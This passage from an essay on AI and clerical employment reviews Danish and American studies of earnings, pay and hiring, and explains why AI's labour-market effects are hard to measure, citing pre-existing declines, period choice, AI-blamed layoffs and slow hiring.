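The Danish economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard reached a more reassuring result in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). In late 2023 and 2024, they surveyed about 25,000 workers in eleven occupations exposed to AI, including office clerks and customer support, at 7,000 workplaces. They linked the answers to government records of each person's earnings and hours.

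This let them compare workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use with similar workers whose employers did not. They found no effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations, and could rule out an average effect of more than about 1 percent. Workers reported saving about 3 percent of their time, or a little over an hour in a 40-hour week.

Neither the Danish nor the American study found that AI had done much harm to workers who already had jobs. The studies differ on newcomers, perhaps partly because the Danish one was designed to compare people in work. A 20-year-old who was never hired as an office clerk has no employer to encourage or discourage her use of a chatbot. The Danish surveys also ended in 2024, before agents could do much office work, and the American gap has grown since. Denmark may well be different, but two more years of data could also change the result.

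### Pay

The evidence on pay is thinner and less consistent. Klein Teeselink and Carey's study of job advertisements, as Manthorpe reports it, points to lower pay for executive secretaries. Kelly Norton earned a six-figure salary as an executive assistant in Las Vegas a few years ago. She told the Financial Times that after months of applying for ten jobs a day, most of the offers she saw were for about half that.

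Brynjolfsson and colleagues, however, found that firms had adjusted by employing fewer young people and had not changed base pay. Both findings could be true. Advertisements give the pay offered to new staff, while payrolls mostly cover people hired earlier. Employers rarely cut the pay of existing staff, so falling pay would appear first in advertisements. But advertised pay can also fall because employers are advertising more junior posts under the same title, or filling the better-paid ones with people they already know. Payscale found that technology companies pay newly hired executive assistants more than existing ones, which is evidence against falling pay for new hires, at least in that industry.

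### Why it is hard to tell what AI has done

Support jobs were already declining, so almost any comparison with other jobs will make AI appear to have reduced them. Suppose one occupation has been shrinking by 2.5 percent a year since long before ChatGPT's release, and another has been growing by 1 percent. Three years after the release, the first will have shrunk by 10 percent relative to the second, even if AI had no effect. A researcher who looked only at the years after 2022 could attribute that whole decline to AI.

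Researchers usually check whether the gap was already widening before 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did this for firms they could follow back to 2018, and found that exposed and unexposed occupations had sometimes diverged before ChatGPT, especially in the pandemic. The exposed jobs were back at roughly their old relative position by November 2022 and then fell below it, which supports their case. The check is harder for secretaries, because their earlier decline was uneven and nobody knows whether it would have slowed without AI.

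The choice of period can also change the answer. Occupations highly exposed to AI grew by 4.05 percent between 2019 and 2024, according to Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago research reported by CFO Dive. This is weak evidence that clerical jobs are safe, because three of those five years came before ChatGPT. The exposed group also includes many managers and professionals, whose growing numbers can hide the lack of growth among clerks.

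Layoffs that companies or newspapers attribute to AI are weaker evidence of AI replacing workers than they seem. The shipping company Maersk announced in the past year that it would cut 1,000 administrative jobs, and the Financial Times mentions this in a story about AI. But shipping companies have many reasons to cut costs, and firms cut clerical jobs long before language models existed. Companies may also prefer to blame AI because that sounds more forward-looking than admitting they hired too many people.

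Some firms seem to be cutting jobs because of what they expect AI to do. Jennifer Maffei, a recruiter of administrative staff, told the Financial Times that big companies had let her clients go because they expected AI to take over various tasks, and that in some cases it would. Where it doesn't, someone else in the company has to do the work. Sassone saw the same thing in the 1980s, when firms cut secretaries to pay for computers and left managers to do much of the typing. AI is a cause of such layoffs, since the companies would not otherwise have made them, but the layoffs are not evidence that the software can do the job.

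The third difficulty is a slow labour market. Since 2022, American firms have been hiring fewer people and also losing fewer, which economists call "low hire, low fire". This makes it hard to find a job, though people who already have one are fairly safe. It hurts the young most, whether or not AI has anything to do with it. It could also produce some of the gap in the ADP data, because many exposed jobs require a degree, so people enter them at 22 or later and depend on firms hiring then. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree.

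Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, suggest that AI's effects may be appearing as slower hiring and not as higher unemployment. If so, researchers who treat the slow labour market as a separate cause and subtract its effect will also remove part of AI's effect. If they don't subtract it, they may attribute to AI the effects of interest rates or of companies having hired too many people in 2021.

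The effect may be especially easy to miss among support workers. When a secretary retires and her employer decides that her colleagues can manage with an AI agent, the company lays nobody off, nobody becomes unemployed, and the job is not advertised. The occupation loses one job, as it has tens of thousands of times a year since 2004, and the figures look the same whether the reason was the agent, the budget, or a boss who had typed his own letters for twenty years.
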